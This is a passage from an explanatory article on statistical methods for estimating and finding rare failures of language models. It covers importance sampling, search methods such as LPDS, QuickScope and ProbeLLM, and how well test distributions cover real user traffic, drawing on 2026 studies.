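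The savings are measured in votes, each of which takes several runs. The comparison is fair when both methods use the same vote size, but a larger saving doesn't necessarily mean fewer runs in total. On the sea-animal question, Qwen's saving rose from 3.7 times with votes of four to 16.4 times with votes of 16. But reaching a standard error of 1% of the failure rate would take roughly 7 million runs with votes of four and 16 million with votes of 16, because each larger vote uses four times as many runs and the failures are rarer.

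Kim and colleagues also knew the true rate, which a tester with a new model would not, because they had simulated a billion votes from the stored answers. They tried many batch sizes, kept only the settings whose 99% confidence intervals contained the true rate about 99% of the time, and took the savings from the best of these. A tester who has to choose one setting in advance may save less, or get an interval that is too narrow without knowing it.

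The proposal samples each slot independently, which makes it less efficient when failures depend on particular combinations of values. Suppose a model fails only with 19 trays of 17 eggs or with 8 trays of 5 eggs. The proposal learns to favour both tray counts and both capacities, but half of the draws that use these values don't cause failures, such as 8 trays of 17 eggs. With ten failing pairs that share no values, nine in ten of these draws would not cause failures. The estimated failure rate would still be correct on average.

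The templates were also small enough for Kim and colleagues to run every instance, which is how they found the concentrations of failures. The method would be more useful for families with billions of instances, but they did not test any. They also did not measure a failure rate near the 0.001% in the paper's title, and the lowest rate they estimated from observed failures was 0.017%. They excluded nine of the 27 combinations of model and template because they found no failures in them, so it's unclear whether failures are as concentrated in the combinations where the model is most reliable.

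The researchers chose to treat every value of a slot as equally common, and all these rates depend on that choice. With importance sampling, a tester can estimate the rate under a different distribution by reweighting the same results. This works well only if the original draws included enough of the instances that are common under the new distribution.

The study tested only small models because of cost, so it provides no direct evidence that the rare failures of late-2026 frontier models are concentrated on a few values, or that the cross-entropy method would find them efficiently.

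### Failures that appear after many runs

Majority voting is meant to filter out failures that occur once in 100 runs on an instance, but such failures can matter if many users ask the same question. Importance sampling can also help estimate how often they occur. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied it to the outputs of small open-weight models for a fixed prompt, and matched estimates from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

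Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, a September study, measured how many rare failures a short test misses. They used 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, so a failure here is an unsafe response rather than a wrong answer. Two small models answered every prompt five times, and then another 150 times in a separate test:

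| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in the 5-run test | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Failure rate in the 150-run test | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with no failures in 5 runs | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of these, prompts that failed at least once in 150 runs | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |

The average failure rate barely changed, because five runs per prompt, across thousands of prompts, are enough to estimate it well. But five runs can easily miss a prompt that rarely fails. A prompt with a 1% chance of failure per run has a 5% chance of failing at least once in five runs and a 78% chance in 150.

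Because one failure in 150 runs is enough to count a prompt as failing, grading errors can easily produce false alarms. The judge was another language model, which agreed with a human on 80% of a sample of 200 responses. If a judge wrongly flagged one safe response in 1,000 at random, about 14% of prompts that never fail would appear to fail at least once in 150 runs. Gemma's figure of 3.8% suggests that random errors were rarer than that for Gemma, but some of the 790 prompts for Qwen may be false alarms.

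Broadwater and Broadwater also tested whether the five-run results could help choose which prompts to run more times. They trained a program to predict failures from the wording and meaning of prompts, then used it to rank the prompts that had passed all five runs. Of the 10% ranked riskiest, 40.8% failed in the longer test for Qwen and 7.1% for Gemma. These rates are 2.54 and 1.87 times the rates for all prompts that had passed all five runs.

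A much simpler method, ranking prompts by their similarity to ones that had already failed, did almost as well, at 2.40 and 1.68 times. But even the 10% of prompts that the trained program ranked riskiest included only about a quarter of the prompts with hidden failures for Qwen and a fifth for Gemma.

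## How can a search find failing questions and confirm that they are hard?

Importance sampling can measure a failure rate because the tester knows the probability of drawing each instance. A tester who mainly wants to find failures can search more freely and use every result to choose the next test. Two methods from 2026 do this. Logic-preserving difficulty scaling (LPDS) searches for hard instances of one template, and QuickScope searches a large collection for hard templates and then confirms that they are hard.

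### Measuring how far a response strays

LPDS uses a score that can rise gradually, whereas the cross-entropy method learns only from failures. Mondorf and colleagues expected a model's response to a hard instance to differ from the way it usually solves the template. They collected 200 of the model's correct responses to other instances of the template, then measured how far each new response was from this reference set.

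One measure is the *Levenshtein distance*, the smallest number of words, numbers or symbols to insert, delete or replace to turn one response into another. LPDS divides it by the length of the longer response and takes the smallest result over the reference set. Suppose the set contains a solution to the egg problem that reads "7 × 12 = 84, 88 − 84 = 4", which has ten numbers and symbols, not counting the comma. For 19 eggs and 5 trays of 3, the correct solution "5 × 3 = 15, 19 − 15 = 4" differs in five places, so its distance is 0.5. The wrong solution "19 ÷ 3 = 6 remainder 1" takes nine changes, so its distance is 0.9.

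The *Mahalanobis distance* compares the model's internal calculations instead of its words. For each token, a language model calculates long lists of numbers called hidden states, with 4,096 numbers each in Llama-3.1-8B. LPDS averages these lists over the whole response, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, to get a single list $h$. If the correct responses have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the score is

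$$(h-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu).$$

Strictly, this score is the square of the distance. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the numbers vary among correct responses, and how they vary together. A gap of 6 adds 9 to the score in a direction where correct responses have a standard deviation of 2, but only 1 where the standard deviation is 6. With only 200 responses and lists this long, $\Sigma$ has no inverse, so the calculation needs an adjustment, such as adding a small constant to every variance.

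Mondorf and colleagues used seven open-weight models from 2024, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They took 100 templates each from GSM-Symbolic, FinChain and the engineering problem set EngTrace, and generated 1,000 instances of each template. The table shows how well four scores predicted errors by Llama-3.1-8B. The *AUC* is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong response has a higher score than a randomly chosen correct response to the same template, so a score that does no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5.

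| Score | GSM-Symbolic | FinChain | EngTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance of the response | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Levenshtein distance of the response | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Perplexity of the response | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Mahalanobis distance of the question alone | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

*Perplexity* is higher when the model assigned lower probabilities to the words it produced. Wrong responses had slightly lower perplexity than correct ones, so the model's confidence was not useful for detecting errors.

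With an AUC of 0.80, the score still ranks a correct and an incorrect response in the wrong order one time in five. For example, a correct response can score high because it uses an unusual method. The Mahalanobis distance also requires access to hidden states, which companies do not normally give outside testers of their commercial models. The Levenshtein distance needs only the text and predicts errors almost as well.

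### Changing slots to raise the score

LPDS looks for high-scoring instances as follows:

1. Start with one instance, such as the original question.
2. Change one slot at a time to each of its other allowed values, and discard any instance that breaks the template's conditions. Add some random instances of the template.
3. Give each candidate a cheap score, the Mahalanobis distance of the question alone, which doesn't require a response.
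4. Choose 16 candidates: about 60% with the highest cheap scores and the rest at random.
5. Run the model on these 16 and calculate the Mahalanobis distance of each response.
6. Keep the 16 highest-scoring instances so far, and repeat steps 2 to 5 from each of them, for 15 rounds in total.

This is a *beam search*, which follows a fixed number of the best candidates at once. It tests up to 3,840 instances per template. The low-compute score is only slightly better than guessing, so the random choices in step 4 are an important safeguard.

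After six rounds of search on GSM-Symbolic, Llama-3.1-8B answered none of the 16 kept instances correctly on the median template. Across all instances in the search, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy was 17.6% lower than on the original GSM8K questions, compared with 9.7% lower on an equal number of random instances. Qwen-2.5-72B's accuracy dropped 9.0% in the search and 2.2% on random instances. Mondorf and colleagues report drops up to five times those from random sampling. Llama-3.1-70B was the most robust model, with a drop of 2.3%, but it correctly answered just 42% of the instances in its highest-scoring 5%.

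These results show that LPDS finds failures faster than random sampling, but not how much the distance score contributes. The template already supplies the correct answers, so a simpler search could vary the slot values of known failing questions without measuring distances. Mondorf and colleagues did not test such a search.

They suggest that the drops reflect reliance on superficial cues and possible contamination. But the search can change numbers as well as names, so it may also be finding harder arithmetic. In the responses they examined, moderately high scores usually came with small arithmetic errors, and the highest scores with more serious failures. A search that changed only the names would help separate these explanations.

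### Training on the hardest instances

Mondorf and colleagues also tested whether training on high-scoring instances makes a model more robust. They took 8,694 GSM-Symbolic instances that Llama-3.1-8B had answered wrongly, divided them into thirds by Mahalanobis distance, and trained a separate copy of the model on each third. They also trained copies on mixtures of the thirds. The table gives the percentage correct afterwards:

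| Training data | 990 test instances | Hardest 133 that the original model missed | 100 original GSM8K questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3 | 0 | 86 |
| Easiest third | 72.9 | 36.8 | 79 |
| Middle third | 81.1 | 53.4 | 88 |
| Hardest third | 83.0 | 85.7 | 86 |
| Random mix | 86.2 | 72.9 | 88 |
| 20% easiest, 30% middle, 50% hardest | 88.2 | 83.5 | 91 |

Training on the hardest third worked better than training on the easiest third, but a random mix beat both on the full test. The best planned mixture beat the random mix by only two points, and each score has a standard error of about one point. That mixture was also the best of ten, so its lead may be partly luck, although it also came first on FinChain.

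The test set has ten instances from each of 99 templates, apparently the same ones that supplied the training data. The gains therefore show that the model got better at new versions of problems it had practised. On the original GSM8K questions, training on the hardest third made no difference.

### Why the worst of many cells looks worse than it is

Choosing the highest or lowest of many results exaggerates how extreme that result is. Suppose a tester runs the egg template 20 times for each of the 400 combinations of capacity and tray count, and the model's true failure rate is 10% in every cell. A typical cell has two failures. Each cell has only a 1.1% chance of six or more, but the tester should expect four or five such cells among the 400. On average, the worst cell has 6.8 failures, a failure rate of 34%, although it is no harder than the others.

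The tester chose this cell because seven of its first 20 runs failed. Another 200 runs should produce about 20 failures, because the earlier bad luck has no effect on new results. The tester should estimate the failure rate from the new runs alone, which would give about 10%. Including the first 20 runs would raise the estimate to 12.3%.

If the tester reruns the ten worst cells 200 times each and reports only the highest new rate, the same problem returns on a smaller scale. That rate will average about 13%. The tester should report all ten rates or rerun the cell with the highest new rate.

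The exaggeration is larger when each cell has fewer runs. One of QuickScope's experiments has 4,440 templates and 20,000 model calls, which is four or five calls per template if they are spread evenly. With five calls, a template with a true failure rate of 80% will fail all five about a third of the time, and then look as hard as one that always fails.

### Giving more runs to the hardest templates

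QuickScope distributes its runs unevenly, using an adapted version of COUP, an algorithm for choosing the best settings for other software. Lundy and colleagues treat each template as an option with an unknown failure rate. Here a template is a combination of settings, such as an arithmetic tree with a depth of 10 and two links into each operation, and a generator fills in the rest of the question.

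COUP calculates a lower and an upper confidence bound on each template's failure rate. A simple version of these bounds comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If a template has failed on a share $\hat p$ of $n$ independent runs, its 99% confidence bounds are

$$\hat p \pm \sqrt{\frac{\ln 200}{2n}}.$$

For example, four templates might have these results:

| Template | Runs | Failures | Measured rate | Lower bound | Upper bound |
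|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| B | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.91 |
| C | 100 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| D | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.71 |

COUP next runs template A, which has the highest measured failure rate, and template B, which has the highest upper bound among the others. C is almost certainly easier than A, because its upper bound is below A's lower bound. D has a lower measured rate than C but could still be harder than A, because its ten runs are weak evidence.

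COUP's bounds account for its repeated checks of many templates. Without this correction, some template would eventually look hard by chance.

A new template has an upper bound of 1, so a search over a huge collection would use up its budget trying new templates. To avoid this, QuickScope starts with 50 random templates and adds others gradually. It draws about half of the new ones at random and uses a random forest trained on the results so far to choose the rest. The random draws allow any template to enter the search, even if the forest predicts poorly.

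Waiting for each answer before choosing the next test would also be slow, so QuickScope sends 20 calls at a time. Ten go to the template with the highest measured rate. To choose the other ten, the program temporarily assumes that each pending call returns its template's lower bound. This lowers that template's upper bound, so the remaining calls tend to go to other templates. The program discards the assumed results when the real ones arrive.

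### Certifying that a template is hard

QuickScope *certifies* a template once its lower bound reaches a threshold the user chose, such as 90%. It then stops testing that template and uses the remaining calls on others, because knowing whether the true rate is 95% or 99% may not be worth hundreds more runs.

The number of runs needed to confirm that a template is hard depends on how many templates the tester is checking. For a single template that fails every run, 44 runs are enough to show with 99% confidence that its failure rate is at least 90%, since $0.9^{44}$ is just under 0.01. To keep the chance of wrongly certifying any of 4,440 templates below 1%, the tester needs 124 failures in a row from a template before certifying it. COUP needs even more because it also checks the results repeatedly during the search.

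In a softer version, called *adaptive certification*, certified templates stay in the search and the threshold rises as more templates are certified. This suits a user who has only a rough idea of the right threshold.

A certificate shows that the grading program rejects most of the model's answers, but the cause may be an error in the template's answer rule. QuickScope may certify such a template among the first, and more runs will not reveal the error. The tester has to read some of the questions and check their answers separately.

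Lundy and colleagues counted timeouts and unreadable responses as correct so that the search would not target formatting problems. This makes the certificates more conservative but hides some failures that users would notice. On one benchmark, 9.3% of GPT-5 mini's responses were unreadable.

### What 20,000 calls found

Lundy and colleagues gave each search 20,000 calls on each of three benchmarks:

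- DyVal had 4,440 possible templates, covering arithmetic, equations and logic.
- Grid Reasoning had more than 2.3 million. It combines two Reasoning Gym tasks, which ask for the shortest path through a grid or the size of its largest island.
- STEER-ME had 303 templates for multiple-choice questions about microeconomics.

Lundy and colleagues mainly tested GPT-5.4 nano with reasoning turned off. They also tested GPT-5 mini with minimal reasoning, using a slightly older version of QuickScope. They then reran the templates that each method ranked highest until each template had at least 200 runs. If that total includes runs from the search, the check is not fully independent, especially for templates that QuickScope had already tested many times.

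For GPT-5.4 nano, QuickScope's ten highest-ranked templates had an average failure rate above 99% on both DyVal and Grid Reasoning, while templates from uniform sampling averaged below 98%. The difference was larger for GPT-5 mini on Grid Reasoning, where the average was about 99% with QuickScope and 95% with uniform sampling. On STEER-ME, all the methods found templates where GPT-5 mini failed 88 to 90% of the time.

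QuickScope therefore found templates only slightly harder than those uniform sampling found, because very hard templates were common enough for both methods to find. Its larger advantage is reliable confidence bounds. On DyVal and Grid Reasoning, the rerun failure rate was within the original bounds for all of the top 100 templates. A family with only a few hard templates would be a tougher test, as would a stronger model with its reasoning turned on.

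The STEER-ME failure rates are odd because they exceed 75%, the rate expected from guessing among four options. A model that does worse than guessing is systematically choosing particular wrong answers, or the answer key may be wrong.

Certification moved some of the effort to lower-ranked templates. On Grid Reasoning, it made the confidence intervals of the top ten templates 8.1% wider on average and those of the next 90 templates 20.0% narrower. A tester who wants a long list of weak spots would probably accept this tradeoff.

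### Choosing what counts as hard

On DyVal, the top five templates were all arithmetic trees of depth 9 or 10 with two links into each operation. A tree of depth 10 has 511 operations. As in the Tower of Hanoi, occasional slips would make almost every answer wrong at that length, so we learn little about any particular weakness from failures on these templates.

Lundy and colleagues therefore tried a second objective, which gives more weight to failures on simple problems:

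$$\text{complexity-weighted error} = \frac{\text{failure rate}}{\log_2(\text{width}^{\text{depth}})}.$$

With a width of 2, the divisor equals the depth. A template with a depth of 10 that always fails scores 0.1, while one with a depth of 2 that fails a quarter of the time scores 0.125.

QuickScope found almost completely different templates when it searched by failure rate and by weighted error, with only six appearing in both top 100s. In the failure-rate search, 76% of the top 100 had a depth of 7 to 10, while in the weighted-error search, 89% had a depth of 2 or 3. The top ten by weighted error still had an average failure rate of 91.1%, compared with 99.4% for the top ten by failure rate.

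The 91.1% failure rate needs checking before it is treated as a reasoning failure. These templates had an average weighted error of 0.46, which implies that nearly all had the smallest possible tree, with a depth and width of 2. In an arithmetic problem, such a tree represents a single operation, apart from any added links or descriptions. If a 2026 model fails such problems nine times out of ten, the cause may be the wording, the answer format or a faulty answer rule.

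QuickScope can use any objective that averages scores from individual runs. It cannot directly search, as Dynamic Boundary Evaluation does, for templates that a model passes half the time, because a single run doesn't show how far a template's average is from 50%.

Even with one objective, a search may return many versions of the same failure. With a threshold of 80%, QuickScope certified 81 DyVal templates, all of them arithmetic. Lundy and colleagues added a *repulsion* penalty for templates that resemble certified ones. They measured the similarity of two templates as the share of the random forest's decision trees that put both in the same final group. With this penalty, QuickScope certified only 46 templates, but six of them were linear equations. On Grid Reasoning, the number fell from 87 to 51, but the certified templates covered a wider range of grids.

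Repulsion is useful for a tester who wants to find different problems to fix. But counting the certified templates would not show which kind of problem is most common, because the penalty is designed to change the mix of problems found.

### Why a search does not give a failure rate

The share of failures in a search depends on how the search works. When Mondorf and colleagues raised the number of random candidates added in step 2 of LPDS from 20% to 60% of the neighbouring instances, Qwen-2.5-32B's error rate fell from 14.5% to 10.6%. The model and templates were the same, so neither figure measures how often the model fails on the family.

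When failures are rare, a search can find them far more often than random sampling. In the harvest template, nearly all of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures are in one small cell, and a search that settled there would find failures about 500 times as often as random sampling.

The tester cannot correct LPDS's results with importance-sampling weights, because the probability of choosing each instance depends on a long chain of earlier scores and is unknown. The simplest way to measure the failure rate is to draw a separate random sample from the distribution of interest.

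Certificates do give a lower limit on the overall failure rate. The 81 certified DyVal templates make up 1.8% of the collection, and each has a failure rate of at least 80%, so if every template were equally likely to come up, the limit would be 1.5%. The actual rate could be far higher, because QuickScope tested many of the other templates only a few times or not at all.

### Writing new questions instead of filling slots

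LPDS and QuickScope can find failures only within existing templates. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents ProbeLLM, a method that uses a language model to write new questions. The method starts from questions in five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, language understanding, programming, common sense and popular misconceptions. The question-writing model can search the web and run Python code to work out or check the reference answers.

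ProbeLLM organises the questions in a tree, where each new question descends from an earlier one. A "macro" step writes a question on a topic unlike those already covered, while a "micro" step makes a small change to an existing question. To decide which branch to extend, the program compares

$$\hat p(v) + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(u)}{N(v)}}.$$

Here $\hat p(v)$ is the share of new questions from branch $v$ that the model has failed, $N(v)$ is the number of times the program has extended that branch, and $N(u)$ is the same count for its parent. The second term favours branches with few tests, much like the upper bounds in COUP. A larger $\beta$ makes the search try rarely tested branches more often.

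Huang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to write 100 new questions from each of the five starting benchmarks, then tested 12 models on them. GPT-oss-20b failed 31 to 46% of the questions, depending on the benchmark, and Llama-3.1-8B failed 71 to 90%. These rates come from a search for failing questions, so they do not estimate how often either model fails in ordinary use.

ProbeLLM then groups similar failures. Another language model describes what went wrong in each answer, and a clustering program groups the failures by both the question and the error. To describe a group, a language model compares the group's most typical failures with borderline ones and with similar questions that the target model answered correctly, which help show where the problem stops. In the five models for which Huang and colleagues report this figure, 32 to 51% of failures did not fit into any group.

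This approach can find problems that no existing template covers, such as a group of GPT-5.2 failures on a specialised topic in spectroscopy. But its reference answers are less certain than those from a checked formula. Five people reviewed a sample of questions and rated 93.6% of the reference answers correct. The other 6.4% matter more for stronger models, which fail fewer questions. GPT-5.2 failed 29% of the questions in one experiment. If it answered the questions with wrong reference answers correctly and the grader marked it wrong, they could account for about a fifth of its apparent failures.

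The failure rate also depends on which model writes the questions, which is another reason for caution. GPT-5.2 failed 32% of the questions written by Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 46% of those written by Llama-3.3-70B. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 31% and 56%. Llama is the weaker writer, so the higher failure rates on its questions may come from more ambiguous questions or wrong reference answers rather than more real weaknesses. The human ratings do not cover each writer separately, so they cannot show whether this is the case.

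ProbeLLM also needs less evidence than QuickScope to treat failures as a pattern. In its theoretical argument, a weakness counts as confirmed when at least one variation of a failed question also fails. But a model with an ordinary failure rate of 10% would fail at least one of 20 variations 88% of the time.

A tester can check a suspected weakness by turning it into a template. One simple question in the spectroscopy group is how many lines a spectrum has when an unpaired electron interacts with $n$ equivalent nuclei of spin $I$. The answer is $2nI+1$, so three hydrogen nuclei with a spin of ½ give four lines. The tester can vary $n$ and $I$, calculate every answer exactly, and measure the failure rate on instances not used in the search.

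## How much of what users send do sampled templates cover?

Template tests measure how often a model fails on questions that a tester's program can generate. Users' inputs have their own probability distribution, called the *deployment distribution*. Someone with the egg problem might type "88 eggs, 7 trays of 12, how many won't fit", or paste a supplier's invoice and ask how many trays to order. How much a tester can conclude about this user depends on whether the template family includes such questions, how often people ask them, and whether a model that fails on the template's wording also fails on the user's wording.

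### Covered and uncovered inputs

Let $C$ be the *coverage*, the share of real inputs that fall inside the family. The failure rate in deployment is

$$r_{\text{deploy}} = C\,r_{\text{in}} + (1-C)\,r_{\text{out}}.$$

Here $r_{\text{in}}$ is the failure rate on covered inputs, at the frequencies with which users send them, and $r_{\text{out}}$ is the failure rate on everything else. Without further assumptions, $r_{\text{out}}$ could be anything from 0 to 1, so

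$$C\,r_{\text{in}} \;\le\; r_{\text{deploy}} \;\le\; C\,r_{\text{in}} + (1-C).$$

Suppose the templates cover 30% of traffic and the model fails on 1% of those inputs. These failures add 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.3% to the overall failure rate. The overall rate is then 0.3% if the model never fails on the other inputs and 70.3% if it always does. Neither extreme is likely, but running more instances of the same templates cannot rule them out, because that only makes the estimate of $r_{\text{in}}$ more precise. The two limits stay $1-C$ apart, which is 70 percentage points in this case.

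Checking a few uncovered inputs is much more useful. If the tester grades the model's answers to 100 random uncovered inputs by hand and finds eight wrong, the 95% confidence interval for $r_{\text{out}}$ is about 3.5% to 15%. If the coverage and the 1% rate are accurate, the overall failure rate is then between about 3% and 11%, a range of about eight points instead of 70.

Coverage depends on which questions count as part of the template's family. Hardly any real questions are covered if they must match the template's exact wording. Counting any wording of the same task raises coverage, but the tester then has to assume that the model fails equally often on users' wording and on the template's.

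The same limit applies to safety tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a model that gives no harmful answers to the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. If the prompts are independent, the tester can be 95% confident that the harm rate on prompts drawn in the same way is below 0.57%. But this doesn't bound the harm rate in deployment unless the tester can justify an assumption that links the distribution of test prompts to the distribution of deployment prompts. The model might fail mainly on inputs that are common in deployment and almost absent from the test.

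### What reweighting can correct

When the family does include the relevant questions, the tester can correct their frequencies by weighting each cell's failure rate $r(c)$ by $D(c)$, the probability that a covered real input falls in that cell:

$$r_{\text{in}} = \sum_c D(c)\,r(c).$$

In the egg template, suppose the model fails 10% of the time when a tray holds 12 eggs and 1% of the time at the other 19 capacities. If all 20 capacities are equally likely, the model's failure rate is 1.45%. But eggs often come by the dozen, so half of the user questions that the template covers might have a capacity of 12. The corrected rate would then be 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5%.

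The correction makes the estimate less precise. Only about 50 of 1,000 uniform draws have a capacity of 12, and each of these now counts ten times as much as before. The estimate is then about as precise as one based on 190 draws from the deployment distribution.

Reweighting also cannot account for questions the template never generates. Many real egg trays hold 30 eggs, but the template's capacities stop at 21. If 40% of users' questions are about trays of 30, the tester has no results to weight for them. Ignoring these questions and rescaling the other weights gives a failure rate for the remaining 60% of questions, which is easy to mistake for the rate for all of them.

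### Generated questions and students' questions

Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, measured such a gap for a chatbot that answers students' questions at a faculty of Warsaw University of Technology. The chatbot searches the faculty's web pages and documents, then writes an answer from what it finds. They had Google's Gemini Notebook write 1,851 questions from these sources, and collected 322 real questions from 89 students through a survey that asked what they had recently needed to know. Although the generated questions did not come from templates, this method also produces many questions with known answers with little effort.

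| | Generated | Students' |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| Questions about class schedules | 8.3% | 27.0% |
| Questions about internships | 9.7% | 2.2% |
| Questions about the academic calendar | 0% | 7.5% |
| Questions with no single source page | 0% | 49% |

Reweighting could correct the different shares of schedule and internship questions. The calendar questions are a gap in coverage, as are the 49% of questions that needed live data or personal details, or were too vague to match to one page. The generator could not produce these because it wrote every question from an existing page.

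Kucia and Gawlik then measured how often the correct page was among the first five search results. They used all the generated questions and the 165 students' questions that had a single source page. Two of the search methods matched questions to pages by meaning only, and the third, a hybrid, also matched keywords:

| Search method | Generated | Students' |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning only (ChromaDB) | 82.0% | 52.7% |
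| Meaning only (Qdrant) | 84.9% | 54.5% |
| Meaning and keywords (Qdrant) | 89.6% | 52.7% |
| Same five most-requested pages every time | 23.3% | 54.5% |

Returning the same five pages for every question (the last row) works as well on the students' questions as the best search method, because so many students wanted the same few pages. The academic calendar alone was the right page for 25.3% of the 165 questions. A score of 54.5% is therefore weak evidence that a search method can interpret students' questions, although the fixed list has the advantage of being chosen with advance knowledge of which pages are popular.

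Kucia and Gawlik conclude that the generated questions led to the wrong choice of search method, because the hybrid ranked first on them but not on the students' questions. The difference on the latter is only three questions, 87 correct against 90, which could easily be chance. A safer conclusion is that the hybrid lost its advantage on the students' questions but was still slower, taking 2.70 seconds per search compared with 1.57 for the meaning-only version of the same system.

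Scores were lower on the students' questions in six of the seven largest topic categories that both sets shared, so matching the category frequencies would not have closed the gap. Short wording probably explains part of the remaining gap, but students may also have asked about different pages within a category. The survey may have encouraged short questions, because people often put less effort into a survey than into a request for help.

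We can learn little about the chatbot as a whole from these scores. The best method found the right page for 90 of the 322 questions, or 28%. Nobody scored 157 of the questions, for which a good response might be to ask for more detail or refer the student to a person. The coverage formula therefore gives a range of 28% to 77% for the share of questions the chatbot could handle well, even assuming that finding the right page always leads to a good answer.

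### Coding requests and SWE-bench

In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) compared what people ask coding agents to do with SWE-bench, a popular benchmark in which a model has to resolve a reported problem in an existing software project. They sampled about 20,000 sessions from an online service in June and July 2026, of which 14,603 involved code, and pooled 1,531 tasks from three versions of SWE-bench. A language model labelled both sets by type of task, technical field, setting and type of user.

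Bug fixing made up 67.4% of the SWE-bench tasks but only 13.8% of the labelled coding sessions. Only 7,590 of the 14,603 sessions had a task label, because many did not fit a single category. Bug fixing would make up 7% of all sessions if none of the unlabelled ones were bug fixing, and 55% if all of them were. Both figures are below 67.4%, so SWE-bench overrepresents bug fixing relative to this service, though the size of the excess is uncertain.

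Coverage is the more serious problem. All the labelled SWE-bench tasks were in the broad category of programming, compared with 53.1% of the labelled sessions. The rest of the sessions had other purposes, such as looking up information. Giving bug fixing less weight would make a SWE-bench score more representative of programming requests, but it would provide no evidence about the other 46.9% of sessions. These figures come from one service, and people may use other coding agents differently.

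### Safety prompts and chat logs

Kaur compared the text of prompts in AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. One measure of similarity was based on shared words, with more weight on rarer ones, and the other used a small language model to represent the meaning of each text. On the first measure, benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the chat queries. On the second, the figures were 0.19 and 0.055.

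This result needs a baseline, because chat queries about cooking, code and history may be just as unlike one another. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) uses such a baseline to study programs that imitate users. It pairs each real conversation with a similar one from a different user, then measures the distance between the two sets. A gap between real and simulated users matters only to the extent that it exceeds this distance.

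Kaur also warns that LMSYS-Chat-1M mostly represents ordinary use. AdvBench and HarmBench may differ greatly from ordinary questions but still resemble what attackers send, as their designers intended. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this. The comparison therefore shows that scores on these benchmarks are not harm rates for ordinary conversations, but it does not show that the benchmarks test attacks poorly.

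### Two samplers, opposite verdicts

Two tests that cover exactly the same problems can lead to different conclusions about a model if the problems appear with different frequencies. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) showed this in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* with BERT, a small language model from 2018. Each problem lists facts about Alice, such as "Alice is happy", and rules, such as "if happy and careful, then calm". The model has to decide whether another statement about her follows.

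They generated problems in two ways. A "rules-first" program chose facts and rules at random and then worked out the answer. An "answers-first" program decided which statements were true and then chose facts and rules that agreed with them. Either program can produce every problem in the family. They trained one copy of BERT on problems from each program and tested both copies on new problems from both. These are the percentages correct, by the number of reasoning steps:

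| Training problems | Test problems | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

A tester who used only problems from the program that generated the training data would conclude that BERT had learned to reason. But scores were much lower at some lengths on the other program's problems. The copy trained on rules-first problems fell to 57.3% on six-step problems, and the copy trained on answers-first problems fell to 53.0% on two-step problems, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Training on both kinds gave high scores on both, but accuracy on six-step problems fell to 55.2% after a small change to the answers-first program.

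Zhang and colleagues trace the failures to statistical shortcuts. For example, adding a rule can make another statement provable but can never make a provable one unprovable, so "true" is a good guess when there are many rules. How often this guess is right depends on how the program chooses its problems. They also set BERT's parameters by hand to solve every problem in the family, which shows that the model was large enough for the task.

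BERT is far weaker than current models, and these copies were trained only for this task, so the result does not show that frontier models use such shortcuts. It is still a reason for caution when a developer has trained a model on a public generator, because new instances from that generator repeat the frequencies the model trained on. A different generator for the same problems would be a better test.

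Uniform sampling also biases a test, because it draws mostly large problems. The logic problems have 5 to 30 possible statements and up to 120 rules, but large problems so outnumber small ones that over 99.99% of uniform draws would have the maximum of both. The effect is smaller for ordinary numbers, but 90% of the whole numbers from 1 to 999 still have three digits. A tester who wants both small and large problems has to choose the size first and then draw a problem of that size.

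### Building tests from real use

Software reliability engineers match tests to real use with an *operational profile*, a list of the things users do with a system and the probability of each. They then choose tests in those proportions. For a language model, the list might include types of task, subjects, lengths and languages.

Shi and colleagues used a similar method to choose 300 coding sessions:

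1. Calculate each category's share of the traffic and give it the same share of the 300 places. A category with 10% of the traffic gets 30 places.
2. Calculate how far each category is from its target. If the category has 12 of its 30 places so far, its shortfall is 18/30, or 0.6.
3. Score every remaining session by adding up the shortfalls of its labels.
4. Choose the session with the highest score, update the shortfalls and repeat.

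This matches the frequency of each label, but not necessarily of combinations of labels. A test could have the right shares of bug fixing and web development but hardly any bug fixing in web development. A covering array would ensure that the combination appeared, but not that it appeared as often as in real use.

Only 129 of the 300 sessions became test tasks. Shi and colleagues removed trivial edits, simple lookups, and tasks that needed private files or systems they could not recreate. They tried to keep the proportions close to those in the traffic while filtering, but they made their detailed comparison with the traffic using the 300 sessions. A score on the 129 tasks therefore reflects performance on harder requests that testers can reproduce, rather than on everything users ask.

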